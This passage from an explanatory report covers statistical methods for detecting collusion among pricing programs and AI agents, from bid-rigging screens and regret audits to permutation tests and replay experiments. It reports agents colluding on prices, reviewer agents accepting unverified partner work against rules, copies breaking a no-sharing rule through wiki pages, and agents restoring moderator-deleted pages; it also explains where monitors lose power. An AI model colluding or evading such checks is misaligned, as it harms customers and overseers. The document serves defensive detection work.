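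### Classifiers trained on known cartels

Some authorities have records of tenders that they know a cartel rigged. Researchers can use these records to train a classifier that combines many screens, such as the spread of the bids and the gap between the two lowest. Huber and Imhof (2019) did this for Swiss construction tenders in *Machine learning with screens for detecting bid-rigging cartels*. Their method correctly classified more than 84 per cent of tenders not used in training.

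The overall figure counts both rigged tenders that were flagged and honest ones that were not, so it is neither a recall nor a false-positive rate. Huber and Imhof also found that when they made false alarms rarer, the number of missed cartels rose much faster than the number of false alarms fell. Suppose one tender in ten is rigged and a classifier correctly identifies 84 per cent of each kind. Among 1,000 tenders, it would flag 84 rigged ones and 144 honest ones.

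Trained models still perform much better than fixed rules. *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (Wallimann, Imhof and Huber, 2020) tested the benchmarks of an earlier Swiss screen, which recognised only 15 per cent of collusive tenders, and between 8 and 14 per cent where the cartel included only some of the bidders. Machine learning classified 81 to 83 per cent of tenders correctly when every bidder belonged to the cartel.

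Cartels that include only some bidders are harder to detect because honest bids obscure the pattern. Imhof and Wallimann (2021), in *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats*, therefore calculated screens for groups of firms instead of whole tenders. On Swiss data, two of their methods wrongly flagged competitive groups slightly less often than they missed collusive ones. An operator with many agents would similarly need to screen groups of agents, since only a small share of them may be colluding.

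These results may not hold for a cartel that behaves differently from those in the training data. Fazekas, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *Public procurement cartels*, report 97 per cent accuracy when they trained and tested on a single cartel, which they describe as typical of the literature. That test is easy because the rigged tenders come from the same firms using the same scheme. Idowu and colleagues cite more encouraging work in which models trained in one country transferred well to others. But people ran all of these cartels. Members of one of the Swiss cartels met at least once a month to discuss future tenders, whereas agents that learned to collude by watching each other's bids might leave quite different patterns.

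### Finding the algorithms in German petrol prices

Screens can also show when firms change how they set prices. Idowu and colleagues report that regulators routinely screen wholesale electricity markets for structural breaks, which are abrupt and lasting changes in how a data series behaves, and for signs that generators are holding back capacity together.

Assad and colleagues (2020) used structural breaks to study German petrol stations. Pricing software had become widely available, but no public record showed which stations used it. The researchers looked for stations whose pricing changed suddenly in ways that suggested software, such as more frequent price changes or faster reactions to rivals. They could then compare profit margins before and after the likely date of adoption.

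The most revealing results came from places with only two competing stations. In the 2020 working paper, margins did not change when one station adopted an algorithm, but rose by 28 per cent when both did. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) also cites the study as finding that prices rose substantially after both firms in a duopoly switched. If the software had only helped stations forecast demand, margins should have risen for a single adopter too. The pattern suggests that the algorithms weakened competition, although it does not show how.

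Assad and colleagues used the breaks to identify likely users of the software, some of whom may have adopted it earlier or later than the data implied, or not at all. An operator who runs the agents knows when it installed or updated them, and can make the before-and-after comparison directly. A platform that hosts other firms' agents may have to infer those dates from the data, much as Assad and colleagues did.

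### Auditing one seller's regret

Most of these methods need data on several firms, but Hartline and colleagues propose an audit that needs only the seller's own records. It measures regret, which is how much more the seller would have earned by systematically replacing its prices with better ones. A cartel member usually has regret because it could win customers by undercutting the others but chooses not to. A competing seller should already have cut its prices to win those customers.

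The audit works as follows:

1. In each round, the seller's algorithm gives every possible price a probability and draws one of them.
2. The seller records the price, the resulting sales and the probabilities.
3. The auditor estimates what the seller would have sold at other prices. Sales at rarely used prices receive more weight, so a sale at a price with a one-in-ten probability counts ten times.
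4. The auditor assumes a cost per unit and calculates how much the seller could have gained by replacing each price it charged with the best substitute.
5. The auditor repeats the calculation for every cost it considers possible. The seller passes if its regret is low for at least one of them.

In symbols, let *pₜ* be the price in round *t*, *xₜ(p)* the sales that a price *p* would have brought in that round, and *c* the cost per unit. A replacement rule *σ* says which price to use in place of each price charged. The average regret over *T* rounds is:

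*R(c)* = max over *σ* of (1/*T*) Σₜ [(*σ(pₜ)* − *c*) *xₜ(σ(pₜ))* − (*pₜ* − *c*) *xₜ(pₜ)*]

Suppose a seller always charges 10 and sells 20 units a round, but would sell 30 at a price of 9. If each unit costs 4, its profit is 6 × 20 = 120 and would be 5 × 30 = 150 at the lower price, so its regret is 30. If the auditor believes that each unit costs 7, they will calculate a profit of 60 at both prices and a regret of zero.

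With these two prices, the regret is 70 − 10*c* for any cost up to 7, and zero above that. If the auditor knows that the cost is between 3 and 5, the regret must be at least 20, and the auditor can fail the seller. If the auditor knows only that the cost is between 3 and 8, the regret could be zero, so the seller passes. The audit therefore misses more overpricing when the auditor knows less about costs.

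The regret can also be small. Hartline and colleagues give an example with specified costs and customer valuations, so the regret can be calculated. Two sellers have competitive prices of about 0.50 and 0.55, and collusive prices of about 0.60 and 0.66. If the second seller keeps its collusive price, the first would earn the most by charging about 0.52, but this would raise its profit by less than 4 per cent. Prices 20 per cent above the competitive level can therefore produce fairly little regret for one seller, and an auditor would need enough data to distinguish it from chance.

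Sellers can respond to shared information without failing the audit, which is an advantage over simple tests of correlation. For example, hotels in a business district can all charge more on weekdays, because higher prices are each hotel's best response to higher demand.

### The 2025 refinement

The original audit required the algorithm to give every price some chance of being used, which many honest sellers would not do. For example, a shop may always prefer 2.99 to 3.00. It may also have no record of its algorithm's probabilities. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removed the requirement. For prices the seller never used, the auditor now assumes the sales that would make the seller's regret as high as the data allow. The seller passes if even this pessimistic estimate is low.

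Suppose the seller in the example has never charged 9 but has sold 35 units at 8. If lower prices never reduce sales, it could have sold up to 35 units at 9. With a cost of 4 per unit, the auditor would calculate a profit of up to 175 at that price and a regret of up to 55. A seller therefore cannot pass the audit just by avoiding the prices that would expose it. If the probabilities are missing, the auditor can estimate them from how often each price appeared over a period, provided the algorithm changes slowly.

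The refinement also gives a stronger reason to compare each price with its own substitute. A weaker test compares the seller's profits with what it would have earned by charging one fixed price throughout. Hartline and colleagues construct a market in which two sellers pass this weaker test even though both charge too much in a substantial share of rounds and earn more than they should under competition. One seller uses a common type of learning algorithm, which favours prices that have done well on average, and the other manipulates that algorithm.

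The audit's main weakness is still its reliance on assumed costs. Hartline and colleagues simulated sellers that used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a program estimates the long-run value of each action. The sellers settled on prices above the competitive level. The audit measured high regret when the assumed range of costs was narrow and accurate, but low regret when the range extended far above the true cost. The researchers conclude that a regulator who knows little about sellers' costs should investigate what costs are reasonable in that market.

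An operator often has better access to cost data than a regulator. The firm that runs a pricing agent knows what it pays for its stock, and a platform could require sellers to report their costs. But the regret audit is supported only by proofs and simulations, with no recall or false-positive rate from real markets. It also covers only one run of an algorithm, so an agent that passes may fail after it learns from new data.

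### High prices without threats

In the usual economic account, sellers keep prices high by threatening a price war against anyone who undercuts the others. Researchers have looked for this kind of retaliation in pricing simulations by forcing one seller to cut its price and watching how the others react. But high prices can have other causes. Hartline, Long and Zhang cite work by Abada and Lambin, who found that algorithms may reach seemingly collusive prices because they have not explored the alternatives well enough.

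A more serious objection is that algorithms containing no threats may normally produce high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues prove that prices can end up near the monopoly level when one seller commits to a low-regret learning algorithm and a second then chooses the prices that earn it the most against that algorithm. This can happen even if the second seller never reacts to anything the first one does. The sellers have made no agreement or threats, and the first would pass a regret test.

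Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains that regulators have traditionally looked for explicit collusion, but algorithms may raise prices without it. An audit of two competing sellers could still catch one that might profit from undercutting the other. But if only one seller submits to the audit, a clean result is little evidence of whether customers are paying too much.

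People disagree about what should follow from a failed test. Hartline and colleagues argue that regulators could require every pricing algorithm to pass and treat failure itself as a violation, since good algorithms can comply at little cost. Most other researchers use screens only to decide where to investigate. Chassang and Kawai point out that suspicious bids are often not grounds for legal action in the United States, where authorities get most of the evidence they can use in court from cartel members who confess in return for leniency.

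For now, it seems right to treat a screen's result as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of collusion. A screen can show that prices are hard to reconcile with competition, but it may have used the wrong costs or left out something every bidder knew. An operator can usually check for these errors using evidence that a competition authority lacks, including the agents' messages and repeated runs under different conditions. The operator also doesn't have to prove that the agents had an agreement before stopping one from overcharging customers.

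### Agents that do not trade

Many deployed agents don't set prices but review code, sort applications or carry out research. Every error rate above comes from markets, so an operator who uses these screens for other work has to measure their error rates again. Some of the screens should still transfer fairly well.

An operator can test almost any repeated decision for independence and exchangeability. In the work-checking environment that Cahyono described, for example, the operator could compare how readily an agent accepts work from its regular partner with how readily it accepts work of the same quality from others. The operator could also check whether two reviewers tend to approve the same faulty submissions, after allowing for how hard the faults are to spot. Without that allowance, honest reviewers will seem to be coordinating, as honest road contractors would if the test ignored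 their local experience.

Operators can examine near-ties for signs of coordination wherever agents compete. If a platform awards jobs to the agent with the best score, agents that barely won should resemble those that barely lost. An agent that keeps winning narrowly against the same rivals is worth investigating. Operators can also look for low variance in review scores or response times, but it is probably a weak sign, because software often behaves regularly without any coordination.

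Classifiers are less promising at present. They need many labelled cases, and most of the available ones are of instructed collusion.

Regret works as a screen for AI agents only where they are supposed to pursue separate goals. In OpenAI's July incident, the agents that risked their own tasks to help others had a large regret measured against their own scores. That would have been a good reason to investigate agents meant to work alone, but agents told to cooperate would be doing their job by making the same sacrifice.

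## How can coordination be told apart from agents that merely act alike?

Agents that run on the same model often make the same choice without agreeing on it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents came online together to build a computer game, and 18 of them each created a branch (a separate line of development in the shared code) named "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents could write short stories about anything they liked, yet in several runs, several agents gave their first story the same title.

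Anthropic explains that agents differ only in their model, their context and the software around them, so when these are the same, agents tend to act alike even if they have a huge range of options. That is why the 18 agents picked one name, whereas a manager would reasonably assume that 18 human programmers who did the same had talked. Before treating a match as evidence of coordination, an operator has to know how often honest agents would match anyway.

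### How often copies agree

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a month. They calculated how often two respondents who had no contact gave the same answer.

| Instructions | Two copies of one model | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 58% | 14% |
| Match the other respondent | 72% | 31% |
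| Differ from the other respondent | 27% | 4% |

Most of the agreement between copies was there before they had any reason to match. A match rate of 58 per cent is normal for two copies of a model, though it would be strong evidence of a link between two people. Even two different models that could give any valid answer agreed 36 per cent of the time, far more than people did.

If a model picks option *t* with probability *pₜ*, two copies that choose independently will match with probability Σ *pₜ*². *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) applied this to agents choosing titles for wiki pages. Qwen3-8B chose one title about half the time, and two independent copies would match with probability 0.30. For two copies of Gemma 3 27B, the probability was 0.64. One copy of each would match with probability only 0.054, because the two models favoured different titles.

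Similar behaviour can also look like a cartel. Anthropic had three to eight agents with the same costs sell the same product. Even without a private channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion, and it may be right, since the agents could watch and react to each other. But identical sellers in full competition would also match prices, close to cost. Matching prices are therefore weak evidence of collusion unless the operator also knows how far they are above cost.

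### Individual and joint behaviour

An agent's individual distribution records how often it takes each action. The joint distribution of several agents records how often each combination of actions occurs. Two agents are independent if the probability of every combination is the product of the individual probabilities:

*P(a, b)* = *P(a)* × *P(b)*

Suppose agents A and B compete in 100 tenders to supply a town with road salt, and each bids either high or low. The lower bid wins, so the town pays the high price only when both agents bid high.

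| How the bids relate | Both high | Only A high | Only B high | Both low | A's high bids | B's high bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| Often match | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Always match | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always differ | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Someone who examined only agent A would see 50 high bids in every row. But the town pays the high price in 25 tenders when the bids are independent, in 50 when they always match, and in none when they always differ. Agents that take turns hurt the town only if they also raise their bids, as cartels that rotate contracts usually do.

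Real agents can behave like this without colluding. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, formed groups of four agents that could not communicate. Each agent decided whether to take part in an activity, and the group did best if a third of its members took part. The prompt also contained a random identifier unrelated to the task.

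When all four agents received the same identifier, average participation was about the same as when each had its own. But all four made the same choice in 91 per cent of groups running GPT-6 Sol and 88 per cent of those running Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with the 19 and 22 per cent expected if the agents had chosen independently. The choices largely fitted a rule of reading the identifier as a number and taking part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. Telling the agents to choose randomly and independently of the others reduced unanimity only to 61 and 69 per cent of groups.

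Four agents voted together nine times out of ten, and the only link between them was a code that somebody had pasted into all four prompts. An operator who saw those votes would probably suspect a secret channel.

### How much dependence is suspicious?

The salt table shows on a small scale why a test needs more than one agent's history, as Xu and colleagues proved. In their simulations, six statistics computed from a single bidder's history had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.55, even with up to 10,000 rounds. A test that compared pairs of bidders could detect every case in the same data. Regret audits also failed to separate colluders from honest bidders, because the honest bidders' unexplained variation already produced at least as much regret.

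Xu and colleagues also measured the dependence between honest agents. They ran 20 language models, most of them older or small, from 19 developers in simulated auctions, using three different prompts for each model. They predicted every bid from public information and kept the residual, the part the prediction didn't explain. The average correlation between residuals was +0.053 for two deployments of the same model and +0.0001 for two different models.

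The correlation between deployments varied by developer, from −0.05 to +0.17. It also weakened as the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. This suggests that an operator could reduce accidental dependence by adding randomness, though the bids might be worse.

A correlation of +0.053 is so small that, under the test Bajari and Ye used on road contractors, a single pair of agents would need nearly 1,400 auctions for it to look significant. But a busy platform could reach that number quickly, and a test for any dependence would then flag honest deployments of the same model. With enough data, the test has to be whether agents are more dependent than honest agents normally are.

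Xu and colleagues studied auctions on Ethereum, a blockchain network, to see how dependent honest bidders can be. In these auctions, firms called builders assemble blocks of transactions and bid to have their block added next. The data covered 24 days, 39 builders and 77,684 bids. A screen that wrongly flags only 5 per cent of honest pairs needed a correlation threshold of +0.81 after the researchers removed pairs they knew to belong to one operator. The threshold fell to +0.50 after they also removed pairs that submitted bids at nearly the same time.

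These thresholds were 20 to 32 times as high as chance variation alone would require. More data did not help, because a longer record makes the measurement more precise but does not make honest bidders less alike. When the researchers used 30 times as many rounds from the same 55 pairs, some of which had a common operator, the correlation that chance could produce fell from 0.15 to 0.03, but the threshold fell only from 0.91 to 0.89.

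The range of +0.50 to +0.81 depends on the remaining builders being honest, which nobody verified. If some of them colluded, the true threshold would be lower. The +0.50 figure also assumes that builders who bid at the same time share infrastructure, but some may be real competitors. And block builders don't run language models, so an operator of AI agents should measure honest pairs on its own system instead of copying these numbers.

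Five of the most suspicious pairs of bidding identities had correlations of up to 0.992 and almost never outbid each other, but each pair belonged to a single operator, which is lawful. Xu and colleagues conclude that regulators should try to count the independent decision-makers in a market instead of trying to detect this kind of collusion. Grouping 40 identities into 23 operators made a standard measure of market concentration about three and a half times as high. A platform could count decision-makers more easily than an outsider if it required firms to register their agents, though this would not show which firms were colluding.

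### Permutation tests

A permutation test estimates how much dependence would appear by chance. It shuffles the records to break any link between the agents, while leaving each agent's individual distribution unchanged. Suppose an operator has the records from the second row of the salt table, where the bids often match:

1. The operator chooses a statistic, such as the number of tenders in which the two bids match. Here it is 80 out of 100.
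2. It keeps A's bids in order and shuffles B's bids at random among the tenders. B still bids high 50 times, but its bids no longer have any connection with A's.
3. It counts the matches again. The average over many shuffles is 50, and the count usually falls between 40 and 60.
4. It repeats the shuffle 999 times, counts how many shuffles produce at least 80 matches, adds one and divides by 1,000. The result is the *p*-value, an estimate of how likely so many matches would be if the agents were independent. If no shuffle reaches 80, the *p*-value is 0.001.

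The operator can still get the wrong answer by shuffling bids between seasons. Suppose half of the tenders take place in winter, when salt is scarce, and each agent bids high in 90 per cent of winter tenders and 10 per cent of summer ones. Even if the agents ignore each other, their bids will match in about 82 of 100 tenders. The test above would produce a very low *p*-value because it moves winter bids into summer. If the operator shuffles B's bids only within each season, the shuffled records will also contain about 82 matches, so a record with 80 will look normal.

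### Mutual information

Counting matches misses some kinds of dependence. For example, one agent might bid in the middle of the range whenever the other bids very high or very low. Mutual information can detect any such pattern. It measures how much the operator learns about one agent's action from seeing the other's:

*I(A; B)* = Σ *P(a, b)* log₂ [*P(a, b)* / (*P(a)* *P(b)*)]

The sum covers every combination of actions that occurs, and the result is in bits. In the salt table, the mutual information is 0 when the bids are independent, about 0.28 when they often match and 1 when they always match. It is also 1 when the bids always differ, so the operator can't tell from a high value whether the town is paying more.

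Small samples inflate mutual information. If two independent agents each used ten price levels equally often, the formula would give about 0.7 bits on average after 100 tenders, more than for the agents in the table whose bids do often match. With 100 possible combinations and only 100 tenders, some combinations will occur several times and others never, which looks like a pattern. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, dealt with this partly by using fewer categories and by subtracting the typical value found in shuffled records, where the same inflation occurs.

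### Choosing the null model

Riedl also shows how much can depend on the null model. Groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents guessed numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low, and they never saw each other's guesses. Because they all received the same feedback, their guesses would tend to move together even without coordination.

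Some groups had plain instructions, some had a persona for each agent, and some had personas and a prompt to consider what the other agents might do. When Riedl removed only a steady trend over time, he found signs of coordination in the groups with plain instructions and those with personas alone. He then used a stricter null model, based on simulated agents that each followed the feedback without regard to the others. Under this model, the signs appeared only in the groups prompted to consider the other agents.

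The same records thus supported opposite conclusions. The stricter null model is more convincing because it accounts for the feedback all the agents received. But other versions of the analysis produced different patterns, and Riedl attributes part of the reversal to the method's sensitivity.

Another approach is to predict what independent copies would do and check whether the agents' behaviour differs. Tan and colleagues had copies of a model take a quiz in which each copy held only some of the answers. The rules forbade sharing, but the copies could write on a wiki and read any page whose exact title they entered. Suppose each of *h* copies that hold an answer has a probability *π* of posting it on the page where another copy looks. If they act independently, that copy will find the answer with probability 1 − (1 − *π*)ʰ. With *π* = 0.2, the probability is 20 per cent for one holder and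 83 per cent for eight.

The researchers estimated these probabilities from games with two copies, allowing for the fact that some copies posted guesses. They then predicted how often copies in larger groups would use another copy's answer. For groups of up to 16, the predictions were typically within 2 percentage points of the results. In groups of 32 or more, copies of four of the five models used another copy's answer more often than predicted. Copies of one of these four models posted more often after reading a page with many notes from others, which the prediction did not account for.

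This experiment also shows that similarity can be harmful. In the smaller groups, the copies broke the rule together largely because they independently chose the same page titles. An operator who found no sign that the agents were influencing one another would have been wrong to conclude that they were following the rules.

### A false alarm in the wiki logs

The agents that took over a German wiki in 2026 clearly coordinated, so researchers can use their logs to check whether a statistical test detects real coordination. Murtuza (2026) tried this in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, and his first result was highly significant but wrong.

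Murtuza counted how many pairs of edits to the same page within 24 hours came from different agents, then shuffled the agents' names among the edits and counted again. But his program had already discarded every pair in which both edits came from the same agent, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs came from different agents and no shuffle could produce a higher count. The test gave a *p*-value of 0.0005, the lowest possible with 2,000 shuffles, and would have given it whatever the agents did. Murtuza caught the error only because the two totals were identical.

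For the corrected test, he chose the pairs without looking at who had made the edits. He also left out a few very busy pages, such as the front page, and agents with fewer than five edits. In 24,052 of the 27,162 pairs, or 89 per cent, the edits came from different agents. This was significantly fewer than in the shuffled records, mainly because individual agents edited the same page several times in a row.

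The result does not mean that the agents worked alone, because the test could hardly have detected coordination between them. If the 606 agents it covered had all made the same number of edits, more than 99 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of edits would have come from different agents. Coordination could hardly have raised that share, while every agent that saved a page twice lowered it. Murtuza acknowledges that the test had limited power. An operator can check for this problem in advance by adding artificial coordination to its logs and seeing whether the test detects it.

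Searching the text worked much better, but only with the right words. A search for generic terms such as "message" and "reply" found 33 page revisions. Murtuza then read a sample of the posts and searched for words the agents used, such as "relay" and "cohort". This second search found 4,320 revisions, nearly a third of the total. He checked 132 of them and found at least one distinctive term in each, which is reassuring but doesn't measure the false-positive rate. The word list was specific to these agents, so an operator would need a new one for each case.

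An operator should therefore not clear a group of agents based on one aggregate statistic. On the wiki, agents built long pages by themselves and also passed answers to one another. The statistic combined both kinds of behaviour and mostly reflected the solo editing. Separate measures gave more detail. For example, in the logs, 62 edits were directly linked to pages that the moderator had deleted, and 53 different agent identities had restored those pages.

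### A proposed detector for shared platforms

Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, proposes a detector for platforms that host several firms' agents and see only their behaviour. It combines five signals:

- mutual information between what agents do and an outcome, such as who wins a tender
- a permutation test that shuffles the agents' identities
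- unusual patterns of wording
- the timing of messages and actions
- the way agents use software tools

A classifier turns these signals into a score. The platform sets the alarm threshold using control runs in which no agent colludes.

Ghanem states that the numbers in the paper's results tables are illustrative placeholders that must be replaced with measurements. The detector's recall, false-positive rate and AUROC are therefore still unknown.

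The design also has unsolved problems. The identity shuffle assumes that honest agents are interchangeable, but a supplier with a depot near the town should win more often than one farther away. In the planned experiments, only the colluders have an incentive to coordinate, so the classifier might learn to detect the incentive instead of the coordination. Just setting the threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, which Ghanem also plans to test, would take about 1,000 control runs.

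Ghanem does establish a limit that applies to any monitor using the same records:

recall ≤ false-positive rate + *δ*

Here *δ* is the largest difference that collusion makes to the probability of any event in the records. If *δ* is 5 percentage points, a monitor with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent can catch at most 6 per cent of cases. A better classifier would not raise this limit, but using other records might, because collusion may leave clearer traces in them.

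### What the null model must hold fixed

A good null model describes honest agents that share everything the real agents share, except contact with one another. The operator can often produce such agents by running the same system with each agent isolated from the others.

These agents should use the same models as the real ones. Checking that the models come from different providers is not enough, because the number of providers may overstate how diverse a group of agents is. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

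The task must be the same too, because models that act independently in one task may not do so in another. In Xu and colleagues' auctions, different models were almost uncorrelated. But when Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 forecasting questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Xu and colleagues suggest that forecasts are more alike because those of all competent models approach the same truth, whereas a bid has no correct answer. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports lower correlations between forecasting errors, 0.68 within a model and 0.40 across models. Even so, ten copies of one model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

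Control runs must use the same prompt, including details that seem irrelevant. When Ezaki and colleagues labelled the shared identifier as belonging to a record instead of an agent, the share of GPT-6 Sol groups that were unanimous fell sharply to 59 per cent. Control runs that leave out an order number or change its label could therefore give the wrong baseline.

Public information can explain much of the apparent dependence. When Xu and colleagues predicted bids from two of the six public features of each order, deployments of one model had a correlation of +0.110. Using all six features and their combinations cut the correlation by about half, to +0.053.

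Timing needs the same care, because one event can set off many agents at once. When Anthropic had agents manage jobs in a system with limited capacity, the agents flooded it with automated requests up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. On a platform, a burst like this could look like an organised attack. The operator should therefore compare agents only with others that faced the same conditions at the same time, as the shuffle within seasons does.

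But an operator can also hold too much fixed. Rivals' past bids are often public, and tacit collusion consists of reactions to them. If the operator uses those bids to predict what each agent will do next, the null model will include the collusion in normal behavior and the test will find nothing. Running the test both with and without rivals' past bids is safer. If the dependence disappears only when those bids are included, the agents may be reacting to one another.

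## What can an operator learn by changing the conditions and watching the response?

Records of past behaviour can show that agents' choices are related, but rarely why. An operator who can rerun the agents can change one condition, keep everything else the same, and see whether the suspicious behaviour changes. For example, someone able to run all four agents from the road salt auction could replay last month's tenders after replacing one agent with a new one. If the other three then bid much lower, their high bids probably depended on the agent that was replaced.

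Language models give varying answers even when nothing changes, so a single replay proves little. The operator has to run both the original and the changed version many times and compare how often the behavior appears in each.

### A reviewer and its usual partner

Suppose an agent reviews other agents' code, and the operator suspects it of going easy on its usual partner. The operator saves the reviewer's records at the moment some faulty code arrives, then replays that moment 200 times. The code is identical each time, but it comes from the partner in half the replays and from a stranger in the other half. The reviewer accepts it 60 times out of 100 when it comes from the partner and 20 times out of 100 when it comes from the stranger.

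The difference is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance, is:

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 100) ≈ 0.063

The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.28 to 0.52, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Only the source of the work changed, so the source must have affected the verdict.

This doesn't prove collusion. The partner may have submitted good work for weeks, and the reviewer may now check it less carefully, as a human colleague might. The operator can check this by replaying sound work too. If the reviewer also accepts sound work more often from the partner than from the stranger, it probably trusts the partner in general. If it accepts sound work equally often from both, trust is a weaker explanation for the leniency towards faulty work. The operator could also give the stranger an equally good record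 and see whether the difference disappears.

The 200 replays also cover only one moment. They show quite precisely how the reviewer treats this piece of work, but give little evidence of how it will treat the next one. To judge the pair as a whole, the operator needs many saved moments and should count each moment, not each replay, as one observation.

### Forcing one agent to deviate

Economists ran tests like this on simple pricing programs before language models set prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had pairs of Q-learning programs compete in a simulated market until their behaviour settled. The programs' average profits ended up about 85 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

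The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single round, to whatever would earn it the most in that round, before letting it choose freely again. Across 1,000 sessions, the rival typically responded by cutting its own price, and both prices then gradually rose back. The price war usually ended after five to seven rounds, and it made the forced cut unprofitable more than 95 per cent of the time.

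When the forced cut was small, both programs cut their prices further in the next round, below the level the researchers had imposed. This fits punishment better than a simple return to the earlier price level, which would have required the programs to raise their prices.

Calvano and colleagues also removed the conditions that make punishment possible. Programs that could not remember past prices could not react to them, and earned profits only slightly above the competitive level. Programs that gave little weight to future profits also came close to competing. These controls are probably as important as the price war, because they show that the same kind of program competes when collusion would not be profitable.

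Critics doubt how much such simulations show about real markets. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, and Calvano and colleagues acknowledge this as an open issue. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that researchers still dispute how large a threat self-learning programs pose outside the few markets with field evidence. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) repeated the forced deviation over 80 runs and concluded that the programs seemed easy to fool, so a firm using them without close supervision would take a significant risk.

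*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) describes one way that programs can learn to collude without threats. It studied pairs of Q-learning programs in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if neither defects than if both do. The programs' choices become linked as they learn. Each mostly experiences cooperation when the other is also cooperating, so it overestimates the value of cooperation and keeps choosing it. Forcing one such program to defect need not provoke retaliation. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) also found no evidence of credible threats between pairs of pretrained pricing policies, and suggests that realistic collusion may not rely on them.

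Sellers run by language models also seem to retaliate rarely. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four sellers in a simulated market for 200 rounds, using the cheapest Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek models and allowing no communication. When all four sellers ran the same model, profits rose 79 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level with Claude, and 72 per cent with Gemini. Lee recorded what happened when one seller newly undercut another, but didn't force any deviations. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini sellers answered with a price cut in the next round only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude sellers 18 per cent.

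Those sellers did not ignore their rivals completely, since they changed their prices in only 8 and 3 per cent of all rounds. But an operator who forced one price cut and watched for a response in the next round would most likely see none, even in a market where prices are near the monopoly level. Retaliation is therefore good evidence that agents are keeping prices high together, but a lack of retaliation is weak evidence that they are not.

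Prices may also be high simply because sellers started high and never lowered them. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 in every run, above the monopoly price of about 2.05. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini markets the price stayed there, so customers paid too much and each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition.

### Replacing a partner

If two agents have learned to collude only with each other, replacing one should end the collusion. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) moved trained Q-learning programs into new settings, where their collusion vanished and did not recover with further rounds. The programs had fitted their behaviour too closely to the rivals they had trained with. Collusion could survive the move when the programs could use only their own past prices, because they then learned simpler patterns.

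Cahyono tested whether language-model agents depend equally on their partners, using the work-checking environment that Shi and colleagues designed. In that environment, the channel between the agents is too small to carry the complete log, so an agent can follow the rule only by rejecting its partner's work, but accepting the work is usually rewarded. Shi and colleagues found that collusion began either with an explicit agreement or with one agent privately relaxing the rule.

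Cahyono let pairs play until both agents had accepted each other's unverified work in two episodes, then saved their history. Cahyono resumed 15 histories from each of three models under several conditions, so each history could serve as its own control.

In one condition, the reward stopped and a new agent with no memory replaced one of the two agents. The new agents never accepted unverified work, so collusion ended in every run. But the remaining agents still accepted it in 73 per cent of their verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99 per cent with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 56 per cent with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. An operator who counted only joint acceptances would have thought the problem was solved.

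In the reviewer example too, comparing how often an agent accepts faulty work from its partner and from a stranger could miss collusion, because an agent that learned the habit by colluding may accept both equally often. Telling GPT-6-Luna agents that they had a new partner made no difference, and they still accepted in 73 per cent of verdicts.

When the reward continued, the newcomers often joined in. With GPT-6-Luna, collusion formed again within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were fresh. With Gemini, it formed again in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15 for fresh pairs. With DeepSeek, it always formed again, but it also always formed between two fresh agents. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was from a different model.

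Replacing an agent with one that runs on a different model also changes more than the relationship between the agents. In Lee's markets, four DeepSeek sellers captured 24 per cent of the possible gain from collusion, but two DeepSeek and two Gemini sellers captured 73 per cent. Lee attributes this to Gemini's high opening price, and to both Gemini and Claude ceasing to respond once prices had settled. GPT sellers instead made prices less stable. Prices settled in 11 of 100 runs that included GPT, compared with 102 of 120 runs without it.

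A change in prices after a swap may therefore reflect the new model's habits rather than any coordination between the old partners. For a clean test, the operator should first swap in a fresh copy of the same model. The evidence on particular mixtures is also fairly weak, because none of the seven differences Lee measured remained significant in the main test after correcting for multiple comparisons.

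### Closing or opening a channel

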